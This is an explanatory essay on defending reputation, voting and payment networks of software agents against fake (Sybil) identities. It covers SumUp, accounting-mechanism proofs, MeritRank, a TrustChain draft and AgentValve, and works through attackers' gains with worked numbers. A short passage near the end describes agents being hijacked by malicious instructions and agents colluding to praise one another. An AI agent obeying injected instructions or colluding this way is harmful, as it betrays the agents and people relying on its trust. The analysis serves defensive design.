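A 2005 result by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman shows that a scoring rule can't be proof against fake (Sybil) identities if it scores accounts from the pattern of ratings alone, so that renaming the accounts would change nothing. An attacker can open one new account for every account in the network and make the new accounts rate one another exactly as the originals do. The best honest agent then has a copy among the attacker's accounts, and the rule must give both the same score because the pattern of ratings around them is the same.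 The attacker therefore controls an account that ranks level with the best honest agent, although it has done no work. The only exception is a rule that gives every account the same score, which is useless for telling agents apart.

Copying ratings can be cheap. Posting a second copy of all 122,798 ERC-8004 ratings on Base would cost about 330 dollars at the median fee there, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

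The argument doesn't apply to a lead agent that computes the scores from its own position. The lead agent knows which account is its own, though the pattern of ratings doesn't show this. It can start from that account and follow only the links to the agents it trusts, then to the agents they trust. No honest agent has linked to the copied half, so the lead agent never reaches it. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) treats a trusted starting point as necessary because nothing else distinguishes honest accounts from fake ones.

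A trusted starting point is not enough by itself to limit the influence of fake identities. EigenTrust starts from a set of pre-trusted peers, but Tran and colleagues point out that an attacker's accounts can still multiply their score by rating one another.

### Counting votes with maximum flow

Tran and colleagues designed SumUp, a system that removes this gain. It counts votes on websites where users rate articles or videos, using the links users create to show whom they trust. An attacker can create any number of links among its own accounts, but only an honest user can create a link from an honest account to a fake one, which the paper calls an *attack edge*.

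SumUp gives each link a limited capacity. A vote counts only if one unit can flow from the vote collector to the voter along links with capacity left. The *maximum flow* is the largest number of units that can reach the voters at the same time. It can't exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates the collector from the voters. The attack edges separate the collector from every fake account, so their total capacity limits the number of fake votes, however many accounts and links the attacker adds behind them.

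If every link had a capacity of 1, a collector with two links could receive only two votes, but raising every capacity would also admit more fake votes. SumUp therefore gives more capacity to links near the collector. The collector divides a fixed number of tickets equally among its own links. Each agent that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links to agents further out. A link's capacity is its number of tickets plus one, so a link that no ticket reaches has a capacity of 1. The collector's own links don't get the extra unit.

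Suppose the lead agent trusts agents 1 and 2. Agent 1 trusts agents 3 and 4, and agent 2 trusts agents 5 and 6. Agent 6 trusts an attacker with 1,000 fake accounts. The lead agent hands out six tickets, so its links to agents 1 and 2 have a capacity of 3 each. Agents 1 and 2 each keep one ticket and pass on two, so the next four links have a capacity of 2 each. Agent 6 keeps its only ticket, so its link to the attacker has a capacity of 1. Agents 1, 3, 4 and 5 vote for a proposal, and all 1,000 fake accounts vote against it.

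| Attacker's position | Honest votes counted | Fake votes counted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accounts behind agent 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 accounts behind agent 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 accounts behind agents 5 and 6 | 4 | 2 |
| The attacker controls agent 2 | 3 | 3 |

A plain count would go against the proposal by 1,000 votes to 4. With SumUp, the attacker can gain a vote by deceiving another honest agent, but not by opening more accounts. It gains most from a position close to the lead agent, where the capacities are larger. In the last case, its votes can also crowd out the vote of agent 5, whose only route to the lead agent runs through agent 2.

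The number of fake votes SumUp admits also depends on how many tickets it distributes. It starts with 100 and doubles that number as long as the votes collected exceed half of it. In the small graph, using twelve tickets instead of six would put one or two on the attacker's link and admit two or three fake votes. The network must therefore be much larger than the number of voters, so that the tickets run out before they reach an attack edge.

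### Guarantees and the test on Digg

Tran and colleagues prove that each attack edge admits about one fake vote on average if the network is well connected, the attack edges fall at random, and the voters are a small part of the network. The chance that the tickets reach any attack edge is less than

attack edges × tickets / users.

With 100 attack edges, 1,000 tickets and a million users, that is 10 per cent. In simulations on the YouTube and Flickr networks and on an artificial one, SumUp admitted an average of close to one fake vote per attack edge, even when nearly a tenth of the users voted. It collected more than 90 per cent of the honest votes when fewer than 1 per cent of users voted. An earlier method, SybilLimit, which decides once which accounts to accept, admitted about 30 fake votes per attack edge.

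The guarantee holds only on average, and an unlucky collector can do much worse. In one simulation with 400 honest voters, one of the collector's four links led directly to the attacker. The doubling rule raised the number of tickets to 3,200, and the attacker used a quarter of them to cast 800 votes. If the collector reports bad votes, SumUp penalises every link on the path to the bad voter, since the attacker can replace any single account, and eventually removes heavily penalised links. This cut the attacker's votes to 97 after one report and to zero after about 22 rounds. But the collector needs some ground truth to know which votes were bad.

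Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to the votes on Digg, a news site that put articles with many votes on its front page. They used the account of Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. Based on the simulations, they expected to collect at least 90 per cent of the votes on each article, but they collected less than half for about 800 of the 137,480 front-page articles. They inspected 30 of the 800 by hand. Ten had an unusually large share of voters who had registered on the day the article appeared, four had very few votes and one was an advertisement. The other fifteen showed no obvious sign of attack.

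Tran and colleagues conclude that at least half of the suspicious articles show strong evidence of Sybil attacks. This seems too strong, because nobody knew which Digg users were fake, and an author's friends may also register on the day to vote. Most of the uncounted votes came from accounts outside the main connected part of the network, mostly ones that nobody followed, but newcomers fit that description as well as fakes do. The evidence is much more convincing for five articles. In each, one voter had links to about 30 accounts that voted for the same article, had similar names and were created on the day the article appeared. Front-page articles with a low share of counted votes later received more negative votes, which suggests that many of them were poor.

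### Scores that buy work

SumUp limits the votes on one question. In many networks, however, a score gives its owner a claim on other agents' work, so every fake account with a good score is valuable. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) studies such networks, including file-sharing programs that serve users according to how much they have contributed. These systems add up the work an agent has done and subtract the work it has received, whereas a reputation system averages opinions about the agent.

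In a system where agents report the work they do for one another, fake identities can defeat even scores computed from one agent's own position. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, prove this for any rule under which a single report from a known agent can raise a stranger's score. Their proof also requires that the rule ignore accounts without links, treat strangers alike and leave agents nothing to gain by lying about their own work. Suppose A has earned the lead agent's trust and reports that a stranger did ten units of work for it. If this report is enough to make the lead agent work for the stranger, it is also enough when A has invented the stranger. Once the fake account has used up its score, A can invent another.

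Seuken and Parkes also offer a partial defence. The lead agent recalculates an agent's score with every group of up to K other agents removed, and keeps the lowest result. This limits how much an attacker with at most K fakes can gain. With twenty other agents and K = 2, it takes 211 calculations. But an honest newcomer needs reports from more than two agents before its score rises, and the defence fails against an attacker that can open a third fake account.

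In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) at Delft University of Technology found a mistake in the proof. The proof treats the attack as requiring no work, although A first had to do honest work to earn the lead agent's trust. If that work is counted, the attack yields only a limited return. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

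Most systems remain vulnerable even with the correction. Stannat and colleagues prove a similar result under one more condition, that adding a second fake beside the first doesn't lower the first one's score. A can then use the same honest work to support any number of fakes. Maximum flow has this weakness when the lead agent computes it separately for each account. If A has done ten units of work, no fake can score above ten, but 1,000 fakes can score 10,000 between them. SumUp avoids the problem within a single vote because all the voters compete for the same capacity.

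A scoring method can resist fake identities only if the fakes have to share a score. Stannat and colleagues prove that an attacker's gain stays limited if, among other conditions, several fakes side by side can't score more in total than one alone, and the total score of a chain of fakes stays bounded however long the chain grows. Most methods based on random walks meet these two conditions. The drawback is that honest agents with the same introducer also have to share a score. Even with the guarantee, an attacker might get back a hundred times the work it put in. Limiting scores also doesn't always limit the work an attacker can obtain with them. Scores from personalised PageRank can't exceed 1, yet an attacker can obtain unlimited work by adding very heavy links in both directions between its account and a single fake.

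*MeritRank*, which Delft researchers proposed in 2022, uses random walks that lose strength as they move away from the starting point. The paper conjectures that no reputation system can be at once suitable for general use, independent of any trusted party and resistant to Sybil attacks. MeritRank gives up full resistance and only limits what an attacker can gain. The conjecture is unproven, but it is consistent with EigenTrust, whose users must choose between scores that suit only one agent and a shared starting point that somebody has to pick.

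### Maximum flow in the TrustChain draft

The TrustChain draft uses seed identities as a shared starting point. Iftode lets developers use either maximum flow or MeritRank to measure how well an ordinary agent connects to these seeds. Each completed interaction adds half a unit of capacity in each direction between the two agents. With maximum flow, the measure is the flow from all the seeds to the agent, divided by the total capacity of the links that leave the seeds. If the result is zero, the agent's whole score is zero, a rule the draft calls the Sybil gate. The agents in a copied network with no link to the original therefore score zero.

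The gate doesn't stop fakes behind an attacker that has some real links. Suppose the links from the seeds have a total capacity of 100 and the attacker can receive a flow of 5. The attacker's connectivity measure is then 0.05, which the formula divides by 3, so its score is about 0.017 if it has at least five partners and an intact chain. Each of 1,000 fakes can have the same score, because the draft computes each flow separately and the fakes can serve as one another's partners. No fake outranks the attacker, but a market that assigned work in proportion to score would give the group about a thousand times the attacker's own share.

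MeritRank handles this case better. With the draft's default settings, a walk continues after each step with probability 0.85. Once it reaches the attacker's accounts, it makes an average of at most 1/0.15 (about 6.7) visits to them before it ends, whether the attacker has ten accounts or 1,000.

Iftode describes the divisor of 3 as the number of independent paths an agent needs for full credit. But the flow formula measures volume, so an agent can get the same credit from many interactions along one path as from a few along each of several paths. If a developer configures no seeds, the score depends only on whether an agent's chain of records is intact, and a new account with no records gets a perfect score of 1. The draft warns that this mode offers no protection against Sybil attacks and recommends it only for closed systems.

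### Limiting money at risk

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, applies maximum flow to payments instead of scores. The capacity of a link is the amount of money one agent will risk on another. A buyer can pay a provider only if one or more chains of links between them have enough free capacity for the whole payment. A smart contract makes the payment and reserves the capacity used on each link.

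If the buyer gives positive feedback, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to provider, worth the amount paid. If the feedback is neutral, or none arrives before the deadline, the contract only releases the capacity. If the feedback is negative, the contract destroys the capacity. While capacity is reserved, no other payment can use it, so all of an attacker's accounts have to share the same links. If honest agents have two links to the attacker, worth 10 dollars each, they have at most 20 dollars at risk at any moment, even if the attacker has 10,000 accounts.

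A new provider has no incoming links, but it can buy some from a *TrustRoot*, an agent that the designers assume to be honest and that serves as a seed. A nonrefundable fee of 10 dollars buys 10 dollars of capacity. A thousand fake providers with 10 dollars of capacity each would therefore cost 10,000 dollars, whereas a fake rating on ERC-8004 costs a few cents at most.

Malicious buyers could misuse negative feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage can't exceed the attacker's payments to honest agents multiplied by the maximum route length minus one. If routes have at most six links, an attacker can destroy no more than 5 dollars of capacity for each dollar it pays. The attacker's net cost could be lower than its payments, because it receives services in return and sellers might refund the money.

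Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a graph of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, which they built from Ethereum transactions. They added up to 10,000 fake accounts behind existing links. The money at risk stayed the same under the prototype, but grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simple rules based on total feedback. The proof already implied this outcome, so the test confirms only that the program follows the proof.

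The results on honest payments are more informative. On the same graph, 44 per cent of the payments that Zhang and colleagues tried had no set of routes with enough capacity. Even with routes of up to ten links, the system admitted only half the payments. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, it admitted every payment, but nobody knows whether a real market would become that dense. A payment over a single link cost about 4 to 21 US cents in fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer.

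The limit applies to the money at risk at any one time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that losses can accumulate. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract releases the capacity and the attacker can use it again. Positive feedback also increases the attacker's capacity. For example, if B sells wrong revenue figures for 10 dollars each to ten clients that can't check them, and all ten are satisfied, B gains 100 dollars of new capacity.

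### Trust given to the wrong agents

All these limits depend on how many links honest agents give to attackers. Tran and colleagues assume that such links are scarce because they reflect relationships that people have outside the website. Software agents may give them more freely. If each of 1,000 honest agents has a 5 per cent chance of linking to a persuasive stranger, the attacker can expect 50 links and about 50 votes. SumUp ignores all but three of each account's incoming links, which helps when many agents trust the same impostor, but the attacker can spread its requests over several accounts.

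A trusted agent can also turn bad, for instance when an attacker hijacks it with a malicious instruction. Every link to it then becomes an attack edge. AgentValve's proof still applies because it holds for any division of the agents into honest and malicious, but the money at risk now includes everything that honest agents had staked on that agent. In SumUp, the damage depends on the agent's position, as it did when the attacker controlled agent 2.

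Much of the harm from this protection falls on newcomers. About 85 per cent of Digg's users were outside the main connected part of the network, and they cast 12 per cent of the votes. A rule that discounts accounts without links discounts these users whether they are fake or not. AgentValve lets newcomers in if they pay a fee, but this favours providers with money over good providers with less of it.

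Genuine agents that collude are a different problem from fake identities, because each has real links from honest agents. If thirty companies agree that their agents will praise one another, SumUp may count all thirty votes. The pattern of their reports might reveal the collusion, but the flow through the network is the same as if they were sincere.

Honest agents can mislead the lead agent in the same way without colluding. The four honest voters in the small graph might belong to different owners but run on the same language model. SumUp would still be right to count them as four identities, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their votes provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent votes.
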